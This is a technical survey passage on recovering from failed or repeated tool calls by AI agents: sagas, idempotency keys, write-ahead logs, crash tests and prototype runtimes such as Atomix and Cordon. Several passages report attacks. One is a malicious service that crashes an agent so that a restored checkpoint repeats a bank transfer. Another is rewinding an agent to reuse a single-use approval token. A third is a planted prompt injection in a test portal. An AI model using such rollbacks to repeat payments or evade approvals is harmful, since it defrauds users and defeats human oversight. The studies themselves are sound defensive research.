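A booking with another company fits neither category. Gray's example is a travel agent who deals with airlines, hotels and car rental firms. The customer sees one transaction, but it involves a separate transaction at each company, which the travel agent can't abort once it is complete. Gray proposed that each completed booking return the name and parameters of the transaction that would reverse it. The system would store these in a log that the user could read, and run the reversing transactions if the customer cancelled the trip.

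### When compensating equals never having acted

If a transaction's result turns out to be wrong, traditional recovery also has to undo every other transaction that used it, directly or indirectly. This is impossible if any of those other transactions have already committed. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) studied compensations that leave the other transactions in place, and defined several kinds of correctness for such compensations.

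Drew and Pu restate the main definition in *Asynchronous Consistency Restoration under Epsilon Serializability*. Let T be the original transaction, C its compensation and D the transactions that depend on T because they used what it wrote. Let X be the history containing T, C and D, and let Y be some history containing only D. The compensation is sound if X(*S*) = Y(*S*), where *S* is the initial state. The final state is then one that the dependent transactions could have produced without T.

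A sufficient condition is that C commutes with every transaction in D, meaning that the order in which they run makes no difference. For a single dependent transaction, the argument takes one line:

C(D(T(*S*))) = D(C(T(*S*))) = D(*S*)

The first step swaps C and D. The second assumes that C exactly reverses T when it runs immediately afterwards.

Suppose an account holds 500 dollars. T adds 100 by mistake, D withdraws 30, and C subtracts 100. The account ends at 470, as it would have without T. If C instead restored the old balance of 500, it would erase the withdrawal. Gray therefore suggested logging the amount of the change instead of the values before and after. Similarly, an agent that repairs a customer record by restoring a saved copy erases any edits a colleague has made since that copy was saved.

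Some compensations don't commute with later transactions, even when both are simple arithmetic. Drew and Pu describe an inventory system in which one transaction multiplies a quantity and a later one subtracts from it. In an invented example, an erroneous multiplication by 10 turns 1,000 into 10,000, and a sale then removes 500, leaving 9,500. Dividing by 10 to compensate gives 950, but the correct figure is 500. Drew and Pu would accept a compensation whose result is within a stated distance of the correct one. This is reasonable for stock counts and bank totals but hard to apply to an action like sending an email, where there is no obvious way to measure the distance between having sent it and not having sent it.

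The condition also fails when somebody has made a decision based on the first effect. Suppose D ships an order if the account holds at least 550 dollars. The mistaken deposit raises the balance from 500 to 600, so D ships an order it would otherwise have held back. Subtracting 100 afterwards corrects the balance but doesn't bring the goods back.

For an agent, the dependent transactions include decisions by people and companies whose records the runtime can't read. For example, a colleague who sees the trip in a shared calendar may decline another meeting. Without a list of these decisions, nobody can prove that a cancellation commutes with them. The runtime can reduce the risk by compensating quickly, before many people see the effect.

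### A trip with three steps

Suppose an agent has to book a refundable flight for 400 dollars and a hotel for 300 dollars, then email the traveller a confirmation. The hotel charges 50 dollars for a cancellation, and the agent can't unsend the email. Assume for now that every failure is definite, meaning the service reports that it did nothing.

| Step that fails | Order: flight, hotel, email | Order: email, flight, hotel |
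|---|---|---|
| Flight | Nothing remains | The traveller has a confirmation for a trip that doesn't exist |
| Hotel | A 400-dollar charge and a 400-dollar refund | The same charge and refund, plus the false confirmation |
| Email | Cancelling both bookings costs 50 dollars; keeping them and retrying the email costs nothing extra | Nothing remains |

The confirmation email goes last because it can't be unsent, and at that point no later step can fail and make it false. If it went out earlier and a booking then failed, the agent could send a correction, but the traveller might already have bought theatre tickets. Putting the email last also fits the saga's guarantee, which requires no compensation for the final step, Tₙ. If the email itself fails, forward recovery (sending it again) is clearly better than cancelling the bookings, since the traveller has both and lacks only the message.

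Only one step can be last, so if the agent also has to email a client, the runtime must be able to retry every step after the first email until it succeeds. The second email probably meets this requirement, but a hotel booking doesn't because the hotel may be full.

The order of the two bookings also matters. Suppose each fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. If the agent books the hotel first, it gets the hotel but not the flight on 9% of trips. Each of these failures costs 50 dollars, for an average of 4.50 dollars per trip. If it books the flight first, a hotel failure costs nothing.

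More generally, let *p* be the probability that a step fails and *c* the cost of undoing it. For two neighbouring steps *a* and *b*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*ₐ) *p*_b *c*ₐ if *a* runs first and (1 − *p*_b) *p*ₐ *c*_b if *b* runs first. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the steps run in increasing order of *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Steps that often fail and cost little to undo go early. An irreversible step has no finite *c*, so it goes at the end. The rule applies only if failures are independent and the steps can run in any order. For example, the agent can't book the hotel first if the dates depend on which flight it finds.

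### Reserving before committing

Try-confirm-cancel avoids some compensations by splitting each step in two. "Try" reserves something without buying it, "confirm" completes the purchase, and "cancel" releases the reservation. In the example, the agent would hold a seat and a room, then confirm both if it got both. If the hotel were full, the agent would release the seat without a charge or refund. Colombo and Pace describe a similar arrangement in which every provisional booking comes with a prepared confirmation and cancellation. The program runs all the confirmations or all the cancellations, depending on how the whole set of bookings turns out.

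If reservations expire, an unknown outcome in the first phase does less harm. Suppose the request to hold a room times out. The hotel may be holding a room that the agent doesn't know about, but it will release the room automatically after, say, 20 minutes. Until then, other guests can't book it, and an agent that keeps repeating the request without an idempotency key could block several rooms.

The expiry also limits what the method can guarantee. In two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding, a participant that has said "I do" can't withdraw on its own, and the coordinator then announces the result. A hotel whose hold expires at 12:20 has agreed only until then. If the airline confirms the seat at 12:19 and the hotel receives its confirmation request at 12:21, the traveller has a flight and no room, and the runtime needs an ordinary compensation for the flight. Under strict two-phase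 commit, the hotel would have had to keep the room for as long as the coordinator was out of contact, which few hotels would accept from a stranger's software.

The runtime should confirm well before the first hold expires, use the same idempotency key whenever it resends a confirmation, and leave the purchase that is hardest to reverse until last. This works only with services that offer holds. An email can't be placed on hold with its recipient, but the runtime can keep a draft and send it after the confirmations.

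### A compensation that times out

If a trip falls through after the hotel is booked, and the cancellation request gets no reply, the runtime doesn't know whether the booking was cancelled. Gray required undo operations to be restartable, meaning that running one again after it has taken effect must change nothing. His databases used version or sequence numbers to check whether an undo had already taken effect. An agent runtime can store the cancellation with its own idempotency key before sending it, then resend it until it gets an acknowledgement.

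If the service doesn't support idempotency keys, the wording of a compensation affects whether it is safe to repeat. "Cancel booking 8141" is usually safe because a booking can be cancelled only once, but "Refund 300 dollars" may pay out 600 dollars if the runtime sends it twice.

Retrying a compensation may not work. The hotel's fee might rise from 50 to 300 dollars at six o'clock, before a retry succeeds, or a company might refuse a refund outright. Some formalisms let a compensation have its own compensation, but Colombo and Pace find that real examples rarely need this, and booking the hotel again would not help here. In their bookshop example, the system notifies a human operator when a compensation fails. Gray's last resort was also to alert a person, with the message "Help, I can't handle this". He considered this better than a fully manual process because the log shows the person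 which steps ran and how to reverse them.

While one compensation is stuck, the runtime should continue with any others that don't depend on it. It can refund the flight while the hotel cancellation is pending, but in the bookshop example, restocking has to wait until the books are unpacked. The runtime should also record the trip as partly compensated, so that nobody assumes it was fully cancelled.

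### A compensation for a step with an unknown outcome

In the usual saga, a step either succeeds or fails. Colombo and Pace explain that a system normally installs a compensation (makes it available for later use) only after the step has succeeded. If the hotel booking times out and the runtime treats it as a failure, it will refund the flight but not cancel the hotel. The traveller may then pay 300 dollars for an unwanted room. If the runtime treats the booking as a success, it may try to cancel a booking that was never made.

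This gap is less serious inside a database because the system that guarantees the saga can read its own log after a crash to see whether a step committed, whereas the agent's runtime can't read the hotel's log.

One remedy is to record the compensation before sending the original request, and to design it so that it also succeeds when there is nothing to undo, which is sometimes called an empty compensation. But a cancellation often needs a booking number, which would have arrived in the lost reply. Gray's proposal has the same weakness, because each transaction returns the parameters of its compensation only when it finishes. Colombo and Pace note that some formalisms install compensations at the start, but that this works only if the compensation doesn't depend on what happened during execution.

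The runtime can avoid this problem if the hotel accepts cancellations by the caller's own key, such as "cancel whatever you booked under K". Otherwise, it can resend the booking under K to get the booking number, and then cancel it. The agent may be buying a room only to cancel it, but this turns an unknown outcome into a known one. Resending and cancelling costs 50 dollars every time, whereas cancelling by key would cost an average of 25 dollars if the booking had gone through in half of all such timeouts.

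If the hotel supports neither method, the runtime has to search the hotel's bookings by name and date. An empty result may only mean that the booking has not appeared yet.

### A cancellation that arrives first

Suppose the runtime sends the hotel booking at 0 seconds with key K, times out at 30 seconds and sends "cancel K" at 31. The hotel finds no booking and correctly replies that there is nothing to cancel. The runtime refunds the flight and closes the case. At 90 seconds the original request, which had been delayed in a queue, reaches the hotel, which books the room and charges $300.

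An empty compensation therefore isn't enough by itself. The hotel must remember that K is cancelled and refuse the booking when it arrives. The following rules cover repeated, empty and early cancellations:

| What the hotel has stored under K | A booking request arrives | A cancellation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Book the room and store "booked" | Store "cancelled" and report success |
| "Booked" | Return the stored reply | Cancel the room and store "cancelled" |
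| "Cancelled" | Refuse | Report success again |

Every cancellation leads to the state "cancelled", and no request can change that state. Once the hotel has processed one cancellation, no copy of the original booking request can leave the traveller with a room, regardless of the order in which the messages arrive. As with ordinary keys, the hotel must save each change and its record in a single transaction, and the protection ends when the hotel deletes the record. If the traveller later wants the room, the agent needs a new key.

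If the hotel keeps no such record, the runtime needs a known limit on the delay, just as it does for resending without a key. It can then wait that long and cancel any booking it finds. Without a limit, it can only keep checking and tell the user that the cancellation isn't certain.

### Agents that plan as they go

According to Colombo and Pace, the formal approaches to correctness they survey all assume that compensations succeed, and several also assume that each one perfectly reverses its step. The resulting proofs show that the system runs the compensations in a suitable order, but they can't show that a given compensation will work, such as whether a particular hotel will honour a cancellation.

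The theory also assumes that somebody has written the compensations in advance. In *A trace semantics for long-running transactions*, Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005) describe the atomicity of a long transaction as an illusion that depends on compensations supplied with the original program. An agent often has no fixed program. It might book a flight, read the result and then decide what to do next. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't write recovery code for such agents because they would have to anticipate every possible path.

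This objection is only partly right. If every tool has a compensation and the runtime logs each call, the runtime can work backwards through the log, even if nobody could predict the agent's path in advance. The RAC prototype does roughly this. Developers then need one handler per tool instead of one per plan, which is much more manageable.

Even when a tool has a handler, the handler must account for the terms of the particular purchase, since one "book flight" tool may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. Somebody must also have authorised the agent to pay any fee. Other tools have no handler. SagaLLM, an earlier prototype, has a language model identify the compensation, and the model may get it wrong. RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects, which is harmless for a weather query but false for an email. It would be safer to treat an unlisted tool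 as irreversible until somebody has checked it.

The log may also miss dependencies. If the agent reads the hotel's address and types it into a taxi booking, the two calls share no booking number, and only the model's context links them. Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would cancel the taxi too, but a runtime that undid only the hotel booking and the steps recorded as related to it could leave a taxi going to the wrong address.

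Putting the irreversible step last is the hardest rule to follow, because an agent that plans as it goes doesn't know which step will be last. It may send the confirmation and then decide that the traveller also needs a rental car. A runtime can hold back every email until the agent declares the task finished, as Gray's system held back real actions until commit. This works for a confirmation, which needs no reply, but not for an email asking the hotel whether the traveller can check in after midnight, because the agent needs the answer before it can choose a flight.

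## Crash tests of agent runtimes

In the cases so far, the runtime lost a reply but still had a record of which request it had sent and under which key. A runtime can also stop partway through a task because its machine restarts, it runs out of memory or a malformed reply triggers a bug. It then loses anything it held only in memory. If it crashes while renewing the subscription, its replacement may have no record of the renewal request, let alone of whether the payment company charged the card. What the replacement can safely do next depends on what the old process saved.

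### Recording the intent before acting

Just as a database logs its changes before making them, an agent runtime can keep a write-ahead record of its tool calls:

1. It saves its intent, meaning the call with its arguments and idempotency key.
2. It sends the call.
3. When the reply arrives, it saves the reply and marks the call as completed.

| When the runtime crashes | What the log contains | What the new process knows |
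|---|---|---|
| Before saving the intent | Nothing | The call never went out |
| After saving the intent, before sending | Intent only | The call may or may not have taken effect |
| After sending, before the service acts | Intent only | The same |
| After the service acts, before saving completion | Intent only | The same |
| After saving completion | Intent and reply | The result of the call |

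Crashes at the three middle points leave identical logs. The runtime can identify some of the harmless cases by also recording when it starts to send. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype runtime that distinguishes three cases after a crash. If the log has no intent, the call never began. If the log has an intent but the runtime can certify that sending had not started, it abandons the call and releases whatever it had reserved for it. If sending may have started, the outcome is unknown, and the runtime does not resend the call on its own. It never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that the action didn't happen. It can determine whether the action happened only if the tool offers something to check, such as a receipt.

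The reservations matter when an agent has permission to do something only once. Agent libOS saves the intent and reserves the permission in a single database transaction, and treats the permission as used if the outcome is unknown. Otherwise, an agent with approval for one purchase could crash, get its approval back and buy again while the first order was still on its way.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, divides the same interval into five crash points. Even at the earliest, when the log shows that a worker process has claimed an action but not yet sent anything, the worker may still be running and could send it later. If a supervisor mistakes a slow worker for a dead one and starts a replacement, both processes could send the same payment.

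Whether a runtime performs an action before or after recording it as complete, a crash between the two steps can leave the record wrong. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this problem for runtimes that save checkpoints, or copies of the agent's state. If the runtime pays before saving the checkpoint, a crash in between may lead to a second payment. If it saves first, a crash may cause it to skip the payment. A payment company can save a charge and its key in one transaction, but the runtime's log and the company's database are separate systems.

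*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the output-commit problem, citing Strom and Yemini's *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985). When a distributed system recovers by returning to an earlier state, it can undo the effects of messages its own machines have exchanged since then, but not of messages sent to outsiders such as a customer or a bank. The system should therefore release a message to the outside world only when it is certain that recovery can reproduce the state that led to the message. For an agent, this means saving the model's decision and the exact request before sending it. The new process can then determine which request the old one was attempting, but not whether it succeeded.

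### Durable execution

Durable execution engines provide this kind of log for ordinary programs. The developer writes a task as a series of steps, and the engine saves each step's result. After a crash, the engine runs the program again from the top, but it uses saved results where it has them and runs only the steps without one. Suppose a task books a flight and then a hotel, and the engine crashes after the hotel accepts the booking but before saving the reply. When the program runs again, the engine retrieves the flight booking from its log and books the hotel a second time.

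Replay works only if the program makes the same decisions each time. According to Zheng and colleagues, Microsoft's cloud service Azure Durable Functions requires deterministic code for coordinating the steps, while the engine Temporal records values that could differ between runs. Neither measure establishes whether an unrecorded call reached its target. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) summarizes the documentation of another engine, Dapr Workflow. Dapr saves its progress and reuses completed results, but it guarantees only at-least-once execution for steps that do outside work. Because these steps can run more than once, the documentation recommends making them idempotent.

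The formal results have the same limit. *Durable Functions* (Burckhardt et al., 2021) proves that the system's execution, including crashes and restarts, matches a simpler model in which nothing fails. Zhang notes that this proof leaves out external calls, because repeated attempts at a step can produce visible duplicates. An engine covered by the proof can therefore still charge a card twice if it repeats a payment call.

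Nexilume Research tested crashes on its own platform, Nexus, which runs agents across cloud servers and users' devices. It killed the agent process just after the third of six steps had changed an outside resource but before the platform had recorded the change. It ran each of four set-ups six times, so each set-up required 36 effects in total.

| Set-up | Effects | Duplicates | What happened after the crash |
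|---|---|---|---|
| No log of steps | 54 | 18 | The agent repeated all three finished steps |
| Log, with a pause when a step is in doubt | 42 | 6 | The platform waited, then the caller asked for a retry |
| Log, with a false declaration that the tool supports reconciliation | 42 | 6 | The platform repeated the third step automatically |
| Log, with a resource that recognizes repeats | 36 | 0 | The resource ignored the repeated third step |

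All 24 runs produced the correct final output, so a test that checked only the output would have missed every duplicate. The log prevented the agent from repeating the first two steps, but only the resource could prevent a repeat of the third. The pause stopped all further effects until the caller stepped in. Callers could have avoided the duplicate by checking the resource first, but in this test they retried without checking.

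A log is also useless if the crash destroys it. In another Nexus test, the testers replaced a server that kept its task history in memory. Restarting the twelve-step task produced the output in all six attempts but repeated all twelve steps each time. Refusing to restart it avoided repeating any steps, but none of those six attempts finished.

### When the restored model writes a new request

A durable execution engine that has saved the model's response can replay that response and send the same request. Many agent frameworks instead restore an earlier checkpoint and ask the model to continue, and the model may then write a different request.

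Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob under a random reference number. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, the model writes a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another 500 dollars. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records. Bob can repeat the attack for as long as the framework keeps restoring the agent.

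The test used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten without one did. This shows that restoring is dangerous, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a language model. An ordinary program that generated its random reference after the checkpoint would also generate a new one when it ran again. The bank would have recognized the repeat if the runtime had created the reference itself, stored it outside the checkpoint and attached it to both calls.

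The small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov also supports this, since the model did not reuse the identifiers it had supplied. Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but doesn't guarantee an identical request. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the output.

Sah and colleagues used a key computed from the call in one of their recovery methods. The key stays the same after the runtime restarts only if the model doesn't reword the call. Their simulated service kept its list of used keys in memory, and they didn't test what happens when the service itself restarts.

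Saving the model's response before acting on it removes most of this problem in crash recovery. But people also restore checkpoints on purpose to try a different approach, and replaying the old response would prevent that. In that case, the runtime needs a record of effects that it doesn't roll back with the agent's state.

Restoring an agent's earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment of approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In their test, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse.

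Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If a new call has the same intent as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the call. If the recipient or another important detail differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not this defence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model may misclassify calls. ACRFence might then suppress a second payment that the user wanted. It also can't return a response if the crash happened before the reply arrived, because none was recorded.

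Zheng and colleagues also found reports of such problems for all twelve agent frameworks and coding tools they examined. The reports describe, for example, CrewAI resending emails and the automation tool n8n repeating charges. None of the twelve enforced exactly-once effects for tool calls. The evidence is mostly bug reports and forum posts, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens.

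### Removing one safeguard at a time

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), the most detailed crash study, separates the safeguards that a runtime might combine. Xu built a runtime with five main protections. It rejects calls without valid authorization, keeps a durable ledger of intents and completions, and gives each action a stable key that the target service checks. After a crash, it queries the target to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation. It also seals its evidence cryptographically so that later tampering is detectable.

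Xu subjected this runtime and six reduced versions to ten classes of fault:

- invalid or outdated authorization
- a crash after the runtime reserves the action
- a crash after it marks the action as in flight, before any effect
- a lost or delayed reply after the effect
- a crash after the effect, before the ledger records completion
- a failure to write the evidence
- a failure to record completion in the ledger
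- a pause or sudden stop
- a replayed or duplicated request
- tampering with the evidence

Xu first collected 96 responses from two models, covering 24 invented cases, and then fed the same responses to every version. No model took part while the faults occurred. The actions added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or moved a case from one state to another. A separate database recorded what actually happened at the target. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts below are per platform and are the same on both.

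| Version of the runtime | Repeated effects | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | None of the 100 crashes between effect and completion record left the outcome ambiguous |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | All 100 of those crashes left the outcome ambiguous |
| Without the ledger | 0 of 300 | All 170 effects checked had no final record; 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded, against 300 for the full version |
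| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | No means of recovery |

The second row is the reason for the paper's title. The target's key check prevented every duplicate, but the runtime never determined whether its actions had happened. An agent in that position can't tell its user whether the ticket exists or safely start a step that depends on it. The result for the ledger is harder to interpret because that version lacked four related functions and Xu didn't test them separately.

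The simpler versions had nothing to suppress a repeat, which makes the difference between 0 and 117 less surprising. The comparison covers only crashes after the effect and replayed requests. Another 100 pairs of trials were meant to test lost and delayed replies, but Xu could not verify that the faults occurred. A later experiment with better instruments gave 0 repeated effects in 100 trials for the full version and 66 in 100 for each simpler one. The remaining 34 trials were all changes of case state, which the target accepted only from a particular earlier state. It therefore rejected the second request, much as a conditional write would. Repeated ticket updates counted as duplicates, even though they may have left the ticket unchanged.

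Reconciliation had favourable conditions in these tests because the target was a local database that the runtime could query directly, and none of the ten faults delays an effect until after the runtime has checked for it. The perfect score therefore doesn't contradict Li's proof about late commits.

The full runtime was also slow, running at roughly one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version on both Linux and Windows. On Linux it completed about 42 operations per second, compared with 319 for the simplest version, and on Windows it completed about 3, compared with 21. Xu didn't time the safeguards separately, and the Windows machine was writing to an external USB drive. The median delay on Windows rose by about 91 milliseconds, which is small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The slowest 1% of operations took about 1.5 seconds longer.

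The full runtime's stricter rule about evidence caused a different failure. The runtime marks an action as completed only after saving the evidence for it. When Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. In 25 trials across the wider comparison, the full version produced exactly one effect but could not complete its record, while the simplest version finished correctly. Xu concludes that designers should decide explicitly whether a runtime stops or proceeds when it can't save evidence. Stopping seems right for a bank transfer, but a user might reasonably prefer a support agent to carry on after adding a note to a ticket.

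The number of trials overstates the evidence. The 96 responses contained only 42 distinct requests, and both platforms used the same requests and code. When Xu grouped the results of the later experiment on lost and delayed replies by case, the full version did better than the simplest in 8 of 12 cases and tied in 4. Xu wrote the runtime, the target and the scoring program, and has not published the code or the full records. All the faults affected a single machine, so the study doesn't cover runtimes spread over several machines that lose contact with each other.

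### Restarting with a different supplier

A target's key check works only if the retry goes to the same target. Agents often have several suppliers for one task, such as two payment companies, and a restarted runtime may choose a different one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* by killing a runtime and reversing its order of preferred suppliers before restarting it. They ran five trials for each combination of three crash points, two ways of storing the runtime's records and two kinds of supplier.

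| Crash point | Runtime's records | Duplicates if suppliers recognize repeats | Duplicates if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | In memory | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Before the effect | On disk | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the reply | In memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the reply | On disk | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After the reply, before the caller gets it | In memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
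| After the reply, before the caller gets it | On disk | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Of the 60 episodes, 25 produced a duplicate, although all 60 reported success. That share depends on which combinations were chosen and doesn't measure how often real systems fail. In 20 of the 25, the runtime had lost its record of the first attempt and sent the request to the new supplier, which had no record of the original supplier's keys. In the other five, the runtime still had a record of where it had sent the request and went back to the original supplier, which didn't recognize the repeat.

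The runtime therefore has to save the chosen supplier with the key and return to that supplier until it knows the outcome. This reduces availability somewhat. In a related test by Waghmare and Sufi, the runtime stopped after a timeout in all 50 cases where the first supplier had done nothing, even though switching would have been safe. It could not distinguish these cases from those where the supplier had acted but the reply was lost.

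Saving the records securely to disk raised the median time per call from 0.20 to 0.42 milliseconds. The overhead was much smaller than in Xu's study, but the runtime did less work for each call and kept its event log in memory. Waghmare and Sufi used scripted requests and invented suppliers on one workstation. They also killed only the process, leaving the operating system running. A power failure would be a harder test of the same records because it can destroy data that the operating system has accepted but not yet written to disk.

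### Restarts with a live model

Zhang tested Agent libOS with scripted crashes and with a running model. In the scripted test, worker processes crashed at six points in the protocol while a separate ledger recorded every call that reached the provider. After a restart, the runtime had to send each call at most once in total, use a receipt where the provider offered one, and otherwise mark the task as needing attention. It also had to reach the same state if it restarted again, and it met all these requirements at all six points.

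The live test had four kinds of task, each run three times with the same model. In one, an agent worked in a simulated customer portal through a real web browser. The runtime restarted partway through, after which the agent received another instruction. The agent had to issue one partial refund with an idempotency key, read the order back to check it, and ignore a malicious instruction planted in the portal. All twelve runs completed their tasks without sending any call twice.

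Twelve successful runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate. An agent that fails one run in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The browser test also restarted the agent before a follow-up instruction, which is easier to recover from than a restart between issuing a refund and recording it. The test doesn't show what the model would do if, after a restart, it found the refund marked as unknown and a customer waiting for an answer.

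## Prototype runtimes that delay or undo an agent's effects

The runtimes in these crash tests send each tool call as soon as the model writes it. Several research prototypes delay some calls instead, sorting effects by whether anyone can undo them and whether the runtime can delay them. For example, an agent can book a refundable hotel immediately, while the runtime holds the confirmation email until every booking has succeeded, much as Gray's database design delayed real actions. This is harder for an agent runtime than for Gray's system because the runtime has to work with tools that other companies control.

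### Sorting effects in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, written in about 2,000 lines of Python, that sits between agents and their tools. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that names the records a call may touch, supplies an idempotency key and assigns the effect to a class, which determines when the tool runs.

| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the task is abandoned |
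|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a database row | Immediately | The real reply | The runtime changes it back |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation | Immediately | The real reply | The runtime cancels and reports what it couldn't recover |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | On commit | A note that the change is staged | The runtime discards the change |
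| Irreversible | Sending an email or a bank transfer | On commit | A note that the call is queued | The runtime discards the call |

As in an ordinary saga, outsiders can see the effects in the first two rows before the task is complete. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that they can use unmodified tools.

### When a transaction may commit

A transaction in Atomix groups the calls whose effects must settle together, such as the bookings for one trip and the email confirming them. It goes through four stages:

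1. **Execute.** Calls run or wait according to their class, and the runtime records everything the agent reads or may change.
2. **Seal.** Once no call is outstanding, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, closes this record. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
3. **Check.** The runtime waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Settle.** The runtime commits and releases the calls it has held, or aborts and compensates.

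The third stage matters when several agents share resources. Each transaction T has an epoch e(T), a number that fixes its place in the order. Each resource r has a frontier, a number that only rises. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to a value e only after every transaction on r with an epoch below e has committed or aborted. If R(T) is the set of resources in T's sealed record, T may commit when

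frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose agent A, at epoch 4, is cancelling an order. Agent B, at epoch 7, is changing the order's delivery address and preparing to email the customer about the change. Both have read version 12 of the order. B finishes first, but the order's frontier is still 4, so the runtime holds the email. A then commits the cancellation, which creates version 13, and the orchestrator raises the frontier to 7. B now passes the frontier check but fails a second check because version 12 is out of date. The runtime aborts B, discards the email and lets B start again from the cancelled order.

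In a simulation with four agents working on the same retail orders, Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Without protection, agents committed about five per run. A lock on each whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds for it, and they waited even when their orders were unrelated.

The frontier covers only work that the orchestrator knows about. If a booking request times out and the orchestrator treats it as cancelled while it is still in the airline's queue, the frontier will rise too early, and nothing inside the runtime will show the mistake. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised the frontier too early, all 200 trials committed out of order. A late commit is therefore as much of a problem for Atomix as for a runtime that checks and retries.

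When a transaction aborts, Atomix discards the calls it has held and runs compensations in reverse order of dependency. It then reports the residue, which is whatever it could not clean up. An effect is "leaked" if an irreversible action took effect before the decision to abort, and "unresolved" if its compensation failed, didn't exist or left a cost. In a "partial commit", one held action was released and another then kept failing. Atomix can't prevent partial commits when it releases two emails, for example, because it has to send them one after the other and the mail servers don't coordinate delivery.

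In tests where compensations failed 30% of the time, Atomix's classification matched the true state in all 600 trials. With the classification switched off, Atomix wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

### Atomix under injected faults

The main test ran GPT-4.1 on τ-bench, a simulated online shop in which an agent handles customers' requests. Every tool call had a fixed chance of a fault, such as a lost acknowledgement, a duplicate delivery or a timeout. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or residue.

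| Method | No faults (10 runs) | 10% fault rate (30 runs) | 30% fault rate (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Atomix scored higher with a few faults than with none, which shows how noisy samples of this size are. At the 30% fault rate, it beat checkpoint replay by only one run, 17 successes to 16. A larger comparison at the 10% rate, with 114 trials for each method, gave success rates of 59% and 54%, a difference that is still not statistically significant.

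Atomix's lead over the other six methods is much larger, but it depends on the pattern of faults. In another experiment, where faults came in bursts of three at an overall rate of about 12%, a runtime with no protection succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 67% for Atomix. A method that combines locks with a log reached only 3% on τ-bench. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, it reached 48% at the 30% fault rate, compared with 57% for Atomix.

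Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote all the competing methods themselves, as small versions that run in the same test program. The saga version's 7% is therefore weak evidence of how a mature commercial engine with well-tuned retries would perform.

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ more when effects can't be undone. In 500 trials, a workflow prepared an email and then had to be abandoned, for example because a tool failed or an agent had read outdated information. Atomix sent none of these emails, while checkpoint replay sent 200, the saga version 400 and the unprotected runtime all 500. In a matching set of trials where sending was correct, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking every email.

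Two of the alternatives, including a version of try-confirm-cancel, also sent no invalid emails. Mohammadi and colleagues argue for Atomix over these mostly because it takes less effort. Its adapters average 17 lines per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the other method. That is a reasonable argument for a company with hundreds of tools, but a company that only needs to protect its email tool could use any of the three.

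### Checking the whole task in Cordon

Atomix doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. In 22 trials with invalid changes, it committed the changes every time until Mohammadi and colleagues added a separate check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built around such a check, aimed at tasks in which each step looks acceptable but the combination isn't. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading logs and notifying the team are both routine, but the message may reveal the key.

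Cordon applies the agent's local changes to shadow state, a separate view of the workspace that the agent can read but nobody else sees. It puts external actions in an outbox, where each entry contains the destination, the contents, an idempotency key and the status of any approval. Cordon also records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the logs. At the end it checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

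Ordinary business software used outboxes before AI agents did. A program saves an outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change it describes, and a separate process sends the message later. A crash then can't lose the message, but it can still leave the outcome of a send unknown. Cordon has the same limitation. After a crash, Cordon resends an entry it had already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it marks the entry for someone to examine.

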